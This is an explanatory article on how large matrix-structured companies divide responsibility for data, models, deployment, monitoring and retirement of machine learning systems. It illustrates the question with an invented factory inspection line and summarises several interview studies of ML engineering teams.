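# Who is responsible for operating machine learning systems in large matrix companies

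## What is a matrix company, and what work does a machine learning system need?

In a matrix organisation, staff report to both a department head and the leader of a project or product. Large companies use this structure to share specialists among many projects at once. A machine learning (ML) model is a program that derives its behaviour from example data instead of hand-written rules. An ML-enabled system is a product or process that combines such a model with ordinary software, data and people. It needs people who understand the data, the statistics, the software and the surrounding business process. In a matrix organisation, these people often work in different departments under different managers, and they may never have agreed who does which part of the work or who is responsible for the result.

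### The matrix organisation

Stuckenbruck (1979), in *The Matrix Organization*, defined the matrix as a structure with "dual or multiple managerial accountability and responsibility". In a conventional hierarchy, by contrast, every employee has one boss. One chain of command in a matrix usually runs through functional departments such as engineering or purchasing, and the other through projects, products or clients. The departments are more or less permanent, while a project ends when its work is done.

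On an organisation chart, a solid line normally joins employees to the manager who supervises them directly and reviews their performance. A dotted line joins them to a second manager with a lesser claim on their time. Stuckenbruck warned that the meaning of both lines depends on local custom, and that in an evenly balanced matrix both lines are solid. The chart therefore may not show employees which manager to follow when the two disagree.

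According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *2.2. Structures*, the Project Management Institute, a professional association, recognises three forms of matrix. In a weak matrix, the department heads hold most of the power over people and resources, and the project leader mainly coordinates. In a balanced matrix, the two share that power equally. In a strong matrix, the project leader directs the staff, and the departments help with hiring, technical expertise and professional development. In *Organizational alternatives for project management*, Youker (1977) treated these forms as points on a continuum from a part-time coordinator to a full project office with its own engineers and cost analysts. He stressed that "strong" and "weak" refer to the power of the project side, not to how well the structure works.

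The matrix structure developed in the US aerospace industry during the 1950s and 1960s. *Matrix Management for Aerospace 2000*, a NASA memorandum (McCarthy, 1980), described a trend towards fewer but much larger programmes that began with the US weapon systems of the 1950s. Weingarten (1990) credited ASD, the US Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division, with first using the matrix. A very large project could become a separate organisation with its own staff for every function if the government customer was willing to pay for it. Stuckenbruck explained that most projects were smaller, yet too complicated for any single discipline. Aerospace firms kept their departments and added project managers who worked across them, so the organisation chart became a grid.

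Unclear duties were an early concern. McCarthy's planning method, which grew out of the Apollo programme, divided the work into tasks small enough for a first-line supervisor. A table then assigned prime responsibility for each task to one of twelve organisational units and marked which others had to support it.

A matrix appeals to large companies mainly because it makes economical use of scarce specialists, letting one engineer work part-time on several projects. It also keeps people of the same discipline together, so their knowledge stays in the company when a project closes. Stuckenbruck listed several disadvantages, including conflicting instructions, struggles over priorities, and slow reactions because a project manager has to consult many people before acting. Stuckenbruck nonetheless saw no evidence that dual authority makes companies ineffective.

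How common the structure is depends on what one counts. *Too Many Teams, Too Many Bosses*, by Sutton and Wigert, reports that 72% of more than 14,000 US employees surveyed by the polling company Gallup in 2019 worked on matrixed teams. That figure includes people who only occasionally work on more than one team. *The Matrix*, by Rigoni and Nelson, gives an older Gallup estimate of 84%, but only 17% worked every day on several teams under different managers, which is the arrangement closest to the two-boss structure.

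### An invented example: the inspection line

In this invented example, a company makes cast metal parts, and a camera photographs each part as it leaves the line. A model gives each image a score for how likely the part is to be defective, and software sends any part above a set score to a reject bin.

Four groups contribute. A sensor department owns the cameras and lamps. A data platform group stores the images. Data scientists on loan from their own department build the model. A production software team runs it on the factory floor. In this field, the first two groups together are commonly called the data team, the data scientists the model team, and the production software group the product team. A project leader coordinates all of them but is nobody's solid-line manager, so this is a weak matrix. When the project closes, the data scientists move on to other work.

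Real companies have similar arrangements. *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues, 2026) studies a semiconductor company with a matrix structure and no central ML team. The company uses models to find and classify defects in images.

### The work, from first data to retirement

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of putting models into use and keeping them there. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers who do this work at companies of different sizes. They repeatedly prepared data, experimented, evaluated and deployed models, then monitored them and responded to problems. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) divides the work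 into finer stages, based on 198 academic and industry publications.

The loop starts with data collection and labelling. Someone gathers raw data, removes duplicates and unusable records, and labels each example with the right answer. For the inspection line, this means marking thousands of images as "good" or "defective". Labelling is harder than it looks because people disagree about borderline cases. One engineer whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed insisted on a clear human definition of every label, and another's company outsourced bulk labelling and kept a team of experts to correct it. In the factory, someone has to decide whether a shallow scratch is a defect. The inspectors who could do so work for the plant and have no reporting line, solid or dotted, to the project.

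The next step is model development, in which a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical settings to match its scores to the labels as closely as possible. Data scientists try many variants and keep few. Most of the engineers who discussed this with Shankar and colleagues expected larger gains from better data than from better model design, so the model team depends on groups it does not manage.

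In evaluation, the team tests the model on examples that it did not use in training. Eken and colleagues separate this from validation, which compares the model with business goals, quality standards and legal requirements. The invented factory needs both. Suppose its line makes 10,000 parts a day and 50 of them are defective. A model that rejects nothing is right about 9,950 parts, an accuracy of 99.5%, but it catches no defects. The company needs to know how many of the 50 defects a model misses and how many good parts it rejects. Lowering the score at which the software rejects a part reduces misses and increases waste. The company has to decide where to set that score by considering cost and safety, because test results alone cannot determine it.

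Youker advised matrix organisations to have the project side specify what is to be done and the departments specify how to do it. That division is hard to maintain here because the miss rate the project can demand (the what) depends on how many images people label and how carefully they label them (the how). Nobody knows how the labelling will affect the miss rate until the data scientists have tried it.

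Deployment makes the model part of other software. It is often a handover, in which one team passes data, a model or a running service to another, and details get lost. Eken and colleagues describe software that sends metric measurements to a model built for imperial ones. Many companies release a new model in stages, first to a test environment and then to growing shares of customers. The engineers in the interviews reviewed the results themselves before each step, even where the rest of the process was automatic.

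Monitoring means checking a deployed system's inputs, outputs and effects, and acting on the results. Typical checks count missing values or compare the day's data with the expected range. Some of the companies in the interviews kept an engineer on call, usually for one or two weeks at a time, and some set a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy for a system that classifies images. The publications in Eken and colleagues' review assign monitoring to different roles, most often MLOps engineers, but also ML engineers, software engineers or a separate operations team.

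Retraining repeats the earlier stages with fresh data. The interviewees' companies retrained at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and none of the engineers described a scientific way of choosing the interval. One called the choice "finger to the wind". Engineers cannot retrain without new labels, so a company that wants an up-to-date model has to keep paying people to label data.

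Retirement is the last stage of the cycle. Someone has to decide when to retire a model, arrange its replacement and decide what happens to the stored data. McCarthy observed that aerospace programmes often do not fully complete an orderly phase-down, with a transfer of resources and a formal critique. Old machine learning models can also linger. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that some of the company's models were six or seven years old. Another said that hand-written filters stayed in place after the model had improved, because removing them might break something else.

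### Why the work continues after release

Ordinary software also needs maintenance, but its rules stay the same until a programmer edits them, and a programmer can write tests that check whether a given input produces the right result. A model's rules come from data, and they can become outdated when the world changes, even if nobody edits the program.

This is called drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between that data and what the model predicts. Both can happen on the inspection line. An ageing lamp can darken the images even though the parts have not changed. A customer can begin to reject scratches it used to accept, which changes the right answer for some images that look the same as before. A check on image brightness would catch the ageing lamp but not the new standard, which someone has to learn from the customer and pass on.

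Drift often leads to silent failure, a fault that produces wrong outputs without a crash or error message. The software still gives every dark image a score, just as it did with the bright ones. Suppose the model used to miss 2% of defects and now misses 10%. The factory then lets through five defective parts a day instead of one, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points, a change few people would notice on a dashboard.

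Ordinary programming mistakes can go unnoticed too. One of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees described a change in which someone had swapped two variables in the training code. Training accuracy stayed high, and a colleague found the mistake only because they happened to read the code closely. Another interviewee found that half the values in one data source had been missing for a long time. Conventional programs can also produce wrong results without anyone noticing, but a model's errors can be harder to notice because the correct answer is often unknown when it makes a prediction. An engineer at a finance company said that feedback on live predictions arrived at least two weeks late and sometimes never came. The invented manufacturer might wait months, until a customer returned a cracked part.

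Another difference is that a small change can have wide effects. Sculley and colleagues at Google named this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". As Shankar and colleagues recount it, a new default value for a single input can alter the behaviour of the whole system. If the sensor department replaces its lamps with a brighter type, it may spoil the model even though it has done its own job well, and its staff have no reason to suspect this unless someone has told them.

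### Responsibility, accountability, authority and ownership

Arguments about who should have noticed the lamps tend to mix up four things that one person can hold separately.

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task. A data scientist whose job includes retraining a model every quarter is responsible for doing so, even if she cannot order anyone to label the new images.

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A plant manager who must tell the board why cracked parts reached a customer is accountable, even if he has never worked on the machine learning model. Philosophers and lawyers dispute how far accountability extends when many people contributed to a failure.

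Authority is the recognised power to make decisions, assign work or stop a system. A shift supervisor, for example, may have the authority to halt the line at any time but no duty to check the model's scores.

An owner is the person or team that is accountable for all or part of a system and has the authority to act on it. For example, the head of production software owns the inspection system if she must answer for missed defects and can send the line back to manual inspection, but not if she can only file a request with the data scientists' department.

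These terms overlap in everyday use. Sutton and Wigert describe Apple's "directly responsible individual" as the person who takes the credit and the blame for a project, which is closer to accountability than to a duty to carry out tasks. A weak matrix separates responsibility from authority almost by design. According to *Project managers are gaining power within matrix organizations*, formal authority is the most important reason people comply with a project manager's request, but project managers in a weak matrix are less likely to have it than any other source of power.

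For the inspection line, some tasks fall to a group without any discussion and others do not:

| Task | Obvious home? | Situation in the invented factory |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cameras working | Yes | Sensor department |
| Store the images | Yes | Data platform group |
| Label images | No | The data scientists need the labels; the plant's inspectors have the knowledge |
| Build the first model | Yes | Data scientists on the project |
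| Set the acceptable miss rate | No | A choice about cost and safety that no group's remit covers |
| Keep the software running | Yes | Production software team |
| Warn others before a lamp or camera changes | No | One department makes the change; another group's model suffers |
| Notice that the model is getting worse | No | The software team sees that it runs; the data scientists could judge its scores but have left |
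| Retrain the model | No | The project that paid for the data scientists has closed |
| Retire the model | No | Nobody has the job of deciding |

The tasks that have a clear owner are mostly ones the departments already did before there was a model, plus the one the company set up the project to do. Several of the others require one group to act on what another group knows. Sutton and Wigert call such work "orphan problems", which everyone agrees are important but no single boss takes on. A stronger project leader could assign some of this work, but only while the project lasts, and the model will probably stay in use well after that.

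## What did interviews inside one matrix company find?

Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues interviewed staff at an unnamed global semiconductor company about problems of collaboration and communication in ML projects. Unclear roles and duties headed the resulting list. The company uses ML in its manufacturing software. It makes small numbers of products by a very demanding process, and an error can affect an expensive, irreversible production step. Training data are scarce, and strict rules govern their use. The company has no central ML team, so each project brings in individuals for their expertise, often from different cities or countries.

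### How the researchers gathered their evidence

The researchers interviewed 12 practitioners in 10 video calls of about 30 to 45 minutes each, because two pairs preferred to be interviewed together. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers followed a fixed guide of mostly open questions but could also ask about whatever came up. They asked about people's main responsibilities, how they worked with other roles, how they documented decisions, which difficulties mattered most and what might help. The researchers used two pilot interviews with software practitioners outside the study to refine the guide.

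The researchers looked for participants who had built, deployed or maintained ML-enabled systems at the company, partly through snowball sampling, in which existing contacts suggest others. The company's workers' council checked the plans beforehand. A company representative introduced each session and left before the questions began.

Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers corrected the text. Every participant then reviewed the transcript and could change or delete any statement. Two of the researchers separately labelled passages in some of the transcripts, compared their labels and settled disagreements by discussion. They repeated this until their list of labels was stable, then applied the list to all the interviews and grouped the labels into 16 challenges. They did not calculate how often their separate labels agreed, so the challenges reflect two people's joint judgement.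 Another pair might have grouped the labels differently, for instance by merging "employee shortage" with "work overload".

Six of the 12 participants were data scientists. The others were two software developers, a system developer, an ML engineer, a process engineer and a physicist. They had 2 to 13 years of ML experience, but eight reported no experience of MLOps and the other four reported a year or less. None was a department head, project manager or product owner. The findings therefore reflect how people who carry out the work see its division, and the people who assign the work might describe it differently.

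### Who did what

The researchers compiled a description of each role from what participants said about their daily work. The company may have official job descriptions that differ. Sorting the descriptions by task shows where they overlap:

| Task | Roles that participants connected with it |
|---|---|
| Extract, prepare and combine data | Data scientists and ML engineers |
| Work with the labelling tool | Process engineers |
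| Develop or train models | Data scientists and ML engineers; physicists; algorithm developers |
| Build or maintain ML pipelines | Data scientists and ML engineers; software engineers; system developers |
| Maintain software infrastructure | Software engineers; system developers |
| Integrate models into other software | Software engineers; system developers |
| Improve production processes | Data scientists and ML engineers; development engineers |
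| Handle logs and operations | Data scientists and ML engineers; system developers |
| Assess reliability and possible failures | Development engineers |

Three groups work on pipelines (the chains of programs that carry data through preparation, training and use), and three groups train models. Physicists know more about the physical process and algorithm developers more about algorithm design, but both may train models for the same kind of project. Job titles don't reliably show who does which work. The system developer (P04) said that algorithm developers often do what other companies would call ML engineering.

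Data scientists have the broadest responsibilities. P01, a data scientist, said they run the entire pipeline, from extracting the data to developing the model, because most teams have no dedicated data engineers or ML engineers. In terms of the invented inspection line, one person can do the work of both the data team and the model team, and may also do some of the product team's work.

This has advantages. P01 valued having a small group of data scientists stay with a project from start to finish, because less knowledge gets lost than in a handover to separate engineers. P09, another data scientist, described a largely automated deployment process that lets model updates go out without continual discussion with other teams. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues conclude that the trouble comes from not defining responsibilities for each project, rather than from overlapping roles in themselves.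 That seems right for the physicists and algorithm developers. Both can train a model, which does no harm if the project has settled who will. Otherwise, both may do the work, or each may leave it to the other.

None of the role descriptions mentions judging a model's outputs after release, retraining it or deciding when to retire it, all of which the inspection line needed. The closest entries are the system developers' tracking and logging and the data scientists' unspecified "operations tasks". This is weak evidence that nobody does these jobs, since participants were describing their work in a short conversation and may have left things out.

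Line managers at the company have little direct involvement in technical subjects, so most communication goes through product owners and project managers. Software architects oversee which developers work on which project and track each project's status. Some teams deal with each other as customer and supplier, with one specifying the result and the other producing it. As participants describe them, these arrangements determine who joins a project and what it should deliver, but do less to establish who within the project looks after the data or the running model.

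### Unclear roles and duties

The researchers use this heading for uncertainty about who is responsible for collecting data and for developing, deploying and monitoring models. They illustrate it with accounts from two data scientists, who describe rather different situations.

P11 said that people often assume data modelling, data storage and the data platform belong to other departments, but that the limits of each department's role are not always clear. The research and development team concentrates on cleaning data. It relies on existing MLOps platforms and is not responsible for providing or maintaining them. P11 therefore knew quite well what the team did not do, but was unsure what the other departments had taken on.

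P01 described something more basic. The company has different groups, but no clear orders about which of them is responsible for what.

An unclear duty can mean that someone has the job and colleagues cannot find out who, or that nobody has it. P11's account fits the first case better, because elsewhere in the interview P11 described data storage and platform infrastructure as the work of specialised departments. Participants also said it is often hard to find the right person for a particular piece of information in such a large enterprise. P01's account sounds more like the second case. A good directory would help people find an existing owner, but it would not help if the company had never chosen one. The researchers count both cases under one heading and did not interview anyone identified as working for the platform departments, so their study cannot show which is more common.

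P11 also gave an example of a problem that can arise at such a boundary. A large database shared by several applications stores types of measurement as numbers, without clear documentation of what each number means. Anyone who wants to use the data first has to work out the meanings, which takes technical effort and knowledge of the manufacturing process. The researchers classify this as insufficient documentation, but it is also a question of ownership, because someone would have to be responsible for explaining the database's contents to all its users.

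Neither account deals specifically with monitoring. The researchers include monitoring in their general description of the problem, but their examples concern data, platforms and the division of work between groups. The participants had little operations experience, so the study is better evidence of confusion before a model's release than after it.

Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues call unclear roles the most critical challenge. They counted how many participants mentioned each challenge, but did not ask them to rank the challenges or estimate how much damage each did, so the one mentioned most often may not have been the most damaging.

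### What makes the confusion harder to resolve

People who know their colleagues well can often work around an unclear duty, because they can guess who is able to do the job and ask them. Four participants said they had limited knowledge of their team members' skills. P05, a data scientist, said that colleagues do not know what P05 can do and "I do not know what they know," and thought this might be the biggest problem. Project teams in this company may consist of people who have never worked together, so the problem can recur with each new project.

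Two participants said they did not know what others were working on. P10 found it hard to keep up with activities in other departments. Someone in that position cannot tell whether another group has started a task or is waiting for somebody else to do it.

The process engineer, P07, described a project that had looked like a simple handover. P07's side did not understand the requirements, and the other departments did not know what they could deliver. The original estimate for the integration was 100 hours of work, but it took about two after the two sides talked directly. This is one person's recollection, and the estimate may have been poor for other reasons, but the example shows how far apart two departments' expectations can be even when both are willing to cooperate.

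Seven participants mentioned fragmented communication in the early stages of a project, when people could still have agreed on duties easily. Six mentioned colleagues' lack of ML knowledge. P04 said people often expect to add an ML component like any other software feature. A project leader who believes this has no reason to ask who will label new data or check the model next year.

Staff shortages also blur roles. Four participants said that some projects had too few data scientists or ML engineers to divide the work, so individuals had to cover the whole pipeline. P09 had been assigned work that would realistically have needed several full-time people. Teams in this position tend to build many proofs of concept (trial versions that show whether an idea can work) instead of developing a few systems thoroughly. If a trial version proves useful, somebody has to turn it into a dependable product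 and maintain it, but the people who built it may have no time left.

The researchers list work overload as a separate challenge with a single mention, but they again illustrate it with P09, so the evidence for the two challenges overlaps. P01 said the data scientists' responsibilities were so broad because the company lacked specialists, which complicates the researchers' view that the matrix structure is the root cause.

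One participant, the physicist P12, felt the lack of a technical leader. The individual contributors were often highly skilled, but frequently nobody "holds all the strings together", especially when the work involved outside organisations. Someone has to judge trade-offs between components and make sure one group's design decisions fit another's. The problem P12 described is mainly a lack of authority, because the parts can fail to fit even when every contributor does an assigned task well. P12 also worked with a partner team with unstable finances and an uncertain future, which made it harder to plan who would do the work later.

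Other challenges also concern who decides. Four participants complained of unclear goals. P04 had to keep explaining to stakeholders why the company needed MLOps infrastructure. Two participants described complicated rules about data, and P01 said it was often unclear whether particular data could be stored in the cloud.

P09's difficulty with trust resembles the shallow scratch problem on the inspection line. P09's models marked more areas as defective than human evaluators did, and some stakeholders concluded that the models were worse. The extra areas might have been false alarms or real defects that people had missed. More modelling will not settle this unless the parties agree on what counts as a defect, and the study does not identify anyone with the authority to decide.

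Documentation could make up for some of this, but four participants found it insufficient. P01 said it often left out the reasons for a decision, such as why someone had prepared the data in a certain way or chosen a particular kind of model. Two participants reported that people ignored the documentation that existed. P08, the ML engineer, said the outside parties who integrate the software rarely consult it. Four participants suggested defining roles and duties clearly, one of 19 approaches the researchers collected.

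### How far the findings reach

The study shows that informed people in several roles experienced these problems, but it is much weaker evidence of how widespread or serious they were. Five of the 16 challenges, including the missing technical leader and work overload, were each raised by only one participant. Low counts are hard to interpret because the interviewers asked open questions. The ten people who did not mention other departments' activities may have been well informed about them, or they may have spent their 40 minutes on other topics. The counting method is also slightly uncertain, because the researchers say they counted the interviews in which a theme appeared but report numbers of participants, and two of the ten interviews had two participants.

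Employees may also have held back, because they knew that the company had approved the study. They could also remove remarks from the transcripts afterwards. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think it had little effect, because participants criticised the company quite freely. If fear of consequences shaped the answers, it probably made the problems look smaller. The choice of participants could have made them look larger, since data scientists who cover for missing specialists have good reason to notice the gaps, while a platform department might consider its duties clear. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the researchers' interpretation against them.

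The researchers argue that in manufacturing, unclear responsibilities can delay production steps and make production less reliable. That is plausible when steps are costly and irreversible, but they did not measure product outcomes or compare defect rates, delays or failures between projects with clear and unclear roles.

They also studied only one company, with unusual products and no comparison firm. Employees of a company with a central ML team might have made many of the same complaints. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), by Nahar and colleagues, is much broader. It draws on interviews with 45 people, including some managers and operations staff, at 28 companies, but only four of those companies were outside technology and consulting. The semiconductor study is useful partly because so little research on this subject covers manufacturers.

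Job advertisements give a little indirect evidence that work across role boundaries is common elsewhere. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, analysed 500 advertisements for ML jobs on five continents. Of those that listed collaboration skills, 60.3% specified working across functions and 28.2% mentioned teamwork. Fewer than a fifth of those that listed communication skills specified writing, although handovers depend heavily on written records. However, advertisements show what employers want from applicants. A company can look for people who work well with other departments without having decided what each department must do.

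## Who is responsible for data, models and deployment in other companies?

Most of the companies studied know who builds the model, but they are often less clear about who must supply good data, turn the model into dependable software and test the finished product. The broadest evidence comes from *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, a study of 28 organisations by Nahar and colleagues. Of its 45 participants, 23 worked mainly on ML and nine on software engineering. None was a dedicated data specialist, so the complaints about data come from people who receive it, and the people who supply it might describe the problems differently.

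For each organisation, Nahar and colleagues drew a diagram of who was responsible for the data, the model, the running service and the product, and marked the reported problems on it. They found no general pattern in how companies divide the work. One organisation resembled the invented inspection line. A small team there built a quality-control system for the company's own production process, but four data scientists at another company built the model. The two teams had a formal, distant relationship, and the product team had more power in negotiations.

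### From the data team to the model team

Disagreements about training data were the most common problem in the interviews. In almost every project, the data scientists were unhappy with the amount or quality of the data they received. At most organisations, the team that builds the model does not collect or own the data and may not fully understand it. Nahar and colleagues distinguish three arrangements according to who supplies it. Three of the 28 organisations used two of them:

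| Arrangement | Who supplies the data | Organisations | The model team's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided data | The product team, from its own stock or from a separate data team | 7 | Weak |
| External data | A public source, or a firm hired to collect or label data | 11 | Little or none with a public source, much more with a hired firm |
| In-house data | Another team in the same company | 13 | Usually weak |

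When the product team provides the data, it answers all the model team's questions, even if a third group collected the data. Product teams often have little idea how much data a model needs. One participant received a spreadsheet with 50 rows and wanted to spend a week or two with somebody who understood the data, because misreading it early affects everything built afterwards. Product teams also tend to hand over a single snapshot, and model teams struggle to persuade them that the model will need fresh data later.

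A model trained on such a snapshot may do well in tests and badly in use because the live data are different, a problem engineers call training-serving skew. For example, if the inspection line's data scientists receive images only from the day shift, they cannot tell from those images that parts look different under the lamps at night. Someone at the plant could tell them, but only if that person knew it mattered.

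Model teams that use public datasets have nobody to ask for corrections. A hired firm is easier to direct because the team can set the standard for the data it pays for, and teams that could hire one were noticeably more satisfied. Even so, they often gave their instructions orally, without a clear written record. One participant gave several labelling companies the same specification and got widely different labels back because the specification was not clear enough.

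The in-house arrangement is closest to a matrix company. The ML project is often a local initiative with limited support from management, and the team that owns the data has other priorities. One participant asked the data warehouse team for help and got very little, because it was hard to show that the project affected the company's profits. Model teams in this position almost never got an agreement to receive data continuously in a given format, quality or quantity. Privacy and security rules could also restrict access, and they forced some teams to work without cloud computing.

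Mailach and Siegmund (2023), in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, use recorded talks by ML practitioners, most of them in leading positions, to explain why teams refuse or ignore requests for data. Providing data takes the producing team time and often brings it no benefit. Withholding data is reasonable for a department that management judges on its own targets, but leaves the model team responsible for the model's accuracy without authority over the data that accuracy depends on.

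Shared data can also change without warning. At several organisations, model teams used databases that many teams shared but few documented. One participant described records with 4,000 or 10,000 features (measurements or properties a model can use as inputs) and could not keep track of them. Another team might change the layout of the data, their typical values or the meaning of a field, and most of the organisations had no system for detecting changes in data quality.

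Mailach and Siegmund add that the producing team may not know that anybody else uses its data. In a central data store, it can be unclear who produced a dataset and therefore who should maintain it. One speaker recalled a developer whose model worked well in training but badly after release. The developer found out by chance that the training data had included only one of the streams that made up the complete data. When data have no owner, as in cases like this, a user may be the first to notice a fault.

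### From the model team to the product team

Somebody has to tell a model team what the model must do before the team can deliver anything useful. Thirteen of the 28 organisations built a model first and designed a product around it, 13 added a model to an existing product, and two worked on both in parallel. The instructions were often vague, whether the model or the product came first. When the model came first, the model team might receive some data and a request to predict something accurately. When the product came first, product teams sometimes promised what no model could deliver. One project manager wanted to claim that the system would produce no false positives (false alarms).

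The requirements that model teams did receive rarely went beyond accuracy, privacy and data security. A few specified how quickly the model had to respond, and only two participants had received a requirement about fairness. Model teams usually did not feel responsible for testing a quality that nobody had asked for.

Nahar and colleagues found three main ways of getting a finished model into a product. They differ in who does the engineering work.

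At four organisations, the model team delivers its training code or a file containing the model, and the product team deploys and runs it. This lets the data scientists concentrate on modelling. However, participants at two of the four had to rewrite the data scientists' code before they could use it, and someone then has to show that the rewritten model behaves like the original. At one organisation, poor documentation meant that knowledge, and even a model, disappeared when staff left.

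One of Mailach and Siegmund's speakers described spending weeks on meetings and emails to help a colleague load a model, then repeating the process for the next version. Some speakers reported slow releases even where data scientists handled deployment themselves, so changing who deploys the models does not necessarily speed up releases.

In 18 organisations, the model team offers the **model as a service**. It deploys the model itself and usually gives the product team an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another and receive answers. On the inspection line, the factory software would send an image and get back a score. The product team does not need to know how the model works, so this seems to be the clearest division of responsibility of the three.

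The arrangement requires the model team to be good at both data science and engineering, but most teams were stronger in one. Of the 18 teams, five were mostly data scientists with little engineering skill, seven were mostly software engineers who had picked up some data science, and only six had a real mixture. Some data scientists disliked looking after infrastructure and wanted engineers to support them. Participants at several organisations saw software engineers doing ML work without understanding it well enough.

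An API can also hide a disagreement between teams, even when each does its own part correctly. At one organisation, the product and model teams had made different assumptions about what input the model would receive. They discovered this late in the project, after much back and forth.

In five organisations, one small team, or sometimes one person, built both the model and the product. They had no other team to blame or wait for, but work still had to pass between people with different skills. Three of the five teams had only data scientists. A member of one struggled to convince the team lead to hire an engineer, and did not want their own job to become mainly engineering. Another organisation had an eight-person team building a health product for a government client, and its only data scientist felt somewhat isolated from teammates.

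The remaining organisation, a startup, had a separate team for deployment. Nahar and colleagues did not measure which arrangement produced better products, so the figure of 18 out of 28 does not show that the service arrangement works best. It also does not show that the arrangement is equally common elsewhere, because they recruited participants through personal networks, events, LinkedIn and recommendations. The interviews show that all three arrangements can fail when the people assigned the engineering work lack the skills or time to do it.

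### Who tests the whole product?

A model can pass its own tests and still fail as part of a product. Suppose the inspection line's data scientists test the model on stored images, and the software team checks that the reject arm moves when it receives a high score. Both tests pass. On the factory floor, the model takes half a second too long, so the arm pushes the next part into the bin. Only a system test, which checks the complete product, would reveal the fault before release.

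Participants at five organisations told Nahar and colleagues that the model team was responsible only for delivering a model with satisfactory accuracy, not for the quality of the product. At five others, participants said that product teams had not planned how to test the whole system, or had tested it only in an improvised way. Some established software companies left this testing to their existing quality assurance department, which had no experience of testing ML products.

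The interviews show that either team can believe its duties end before the system test. They do not clearly document a company in which both teams declined to take on that test, because the two groups of five do not overlap. Both teams could easily hold this belief in a company that does not explicitly assign the test.

Many model teams were also unsure when their work was good enough. They had no agreed target and did not know what the live data would look like. Participants at several organisations reported occasional informal inspections instead of systematic evaluation, and other teams then had less confidence in the model. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the product team should probably be responsible for system testing. It would need a budget for the work and the model team's help to decide what to measure.

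### What each role assumes about the others

Even when a company has assigned every task, people may fail to pass on information the next person needs. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya studied this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), using 20 interviews conducted between November 2019 and July 2020. They looked for "mismatches", problems that arose because a data scientist, software engineer or operations worker had made a wrong assumption about part of the system. They counted a problem only if sharing information would have prevented it.

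The interviews revealed 140 mismatches, involving 232 pieces of information that someone had not passed on. The trained model accounted for 36% of these, more than any other part of the system. The most common omissions were test cases with suitable data and a specification of how the model should behave. One software engineer had never managed to get the data scientists to describe the components or provide reasonable tests for them.

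Data scientists had complaints too. About 15% of the missing information concerned the model's task and purpose. One data scientist described a typical assignment as "we have a lot of data. Go do some data science to it". Whoever gets this assignment has to decide what problem the company wants to solve, although somebody else probably has the authority to decide that.

Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 31 practitioners, about half of whom they had already interviewed. All 16 data scientists thought it important to share the results of a model's evaluation, compared with eight of the ten software engineers. All ten engineers wanted test cases, an explanation of the model's outputs and a record of its limitations. The researchers suggest that these different priorities contribute to mismatches. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and most respondents rated almost everything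 as important.

The researchers asked interviewees to recommend data scientists, software engineers and operations workers for the survey, but most could not identify an operations person on their team. Their teams may have used a different job title, or nobody may have had the job of running the system.

The researchers left out some important causes of trouble because they excluded problems that better information could not have solved, such as a shortage of training data. One participant had 50 rows of data and needed somebody with the authority and budget to collect more.

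### Silos and missing leadership

Mailach and Siegmund looked at these problems from higher up in the organisation. They analysed 73 talks and discussions, 66 hours in total, recorded between April 2020 and May 2022 in an online community of people who put ML models into use. They identified 17 anti-patterns, meaning recurring situations or habits that cause trouble, and 16 causes.

They traced six of the anti-patterns to organisational silos, in which teams work separately and struggle to pass on data or models. These include slow releases, tension between data scientists and engineers, and difficulty obtaining data. They traced another five to poor communication. For example, two teams might develop slightly different versions of the same feature, and each would then have to correct its own version whenever the definition changed. Some teams built their own infrastructure although a central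 provider was already responsible for it, and a few of these systems did not follow the company's security standards.

The other six arose from what the researchers call a leadership vacuum, in which nobody with authority acts, or the person who acts knows too little about data science. One speaker's company kept hiring data scientists to build data pipelines and databases, work that needed engineers. Managers assumed anyone with "data" in their title could do it. Unclear job titles made such mistakes more likely.

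Technical choices can also lack a decision maker. One speaker described a developer who built a data pipeline in Scala, a programming language the rest of the team did not use. Maintenance then took days, and at times the team could not manage the code at all. The developer was responsible for building the pipeline, but nobody had used their authority to ask who would maintain it. At other companies, teams kept building trial versions with no plan to turn any into a product.

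The interview studies mostly represent people who carry out the work, while the talks include managers and technical leaders, who also describe the problems as organisational. But speakers choose stories that will interest an audience, and some of the stories were about former colleagues or other companies. About 15% of the companies represented were consultancies and another 15% sold ML platforms, and both groups have a commercial interest in other companies' difficulties. Mailach and Siegmund did not report how often each anti-pattern came up, because a frequent complaint is not necessarily a serious one.

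Their findings match 11 of the challenges that Nahar and colleagues reported, including unannounced data changes and model teams' weak bargaining position. This agreement is useful because the sources are so different, although the researchers made the comparison themselves after reading the earlier work. None of the 11 matches concerns system testing, so the evidence that neither team takes responsibility for it comes mainly from Nahar and colleagues' interviews.

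### What newer studies add

These interviews and talks are now more than four years old. Later research confirms many of the complaints. In the semiconductor study, for example, participants still described overlapping and uncertain roles in 2026. But the later research also includes companies that divide the work more clearly, and it makes the causes of the problems somewhat less certain.

*MLOps* (Faubel and Schmid, 2024) studied three large European industrial companies between August 2022 and February 2023. All three had a dedicated MLOps team and a defined process for deploying models. At a car manufacturer, the MLOps team managed the ML tools, other teams managed storage and the software environment, and a hardware team managed the machines. Another of the three avoided one data handover by making its own training images. Its staff photographed wires in the right position, then moved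 or removed them and took more pictures.

A large manufacturer can therefore have clear ownership. The researchers chose companies with mature practices, and each company's contact person chose the interviewees, so these are probably favourable examples. Even so, a product owner at one company said that teams still partly lacked good guidance on which technical path to follow. Owning a shared platform also differs from being responsible for the results of each model that runs on it.

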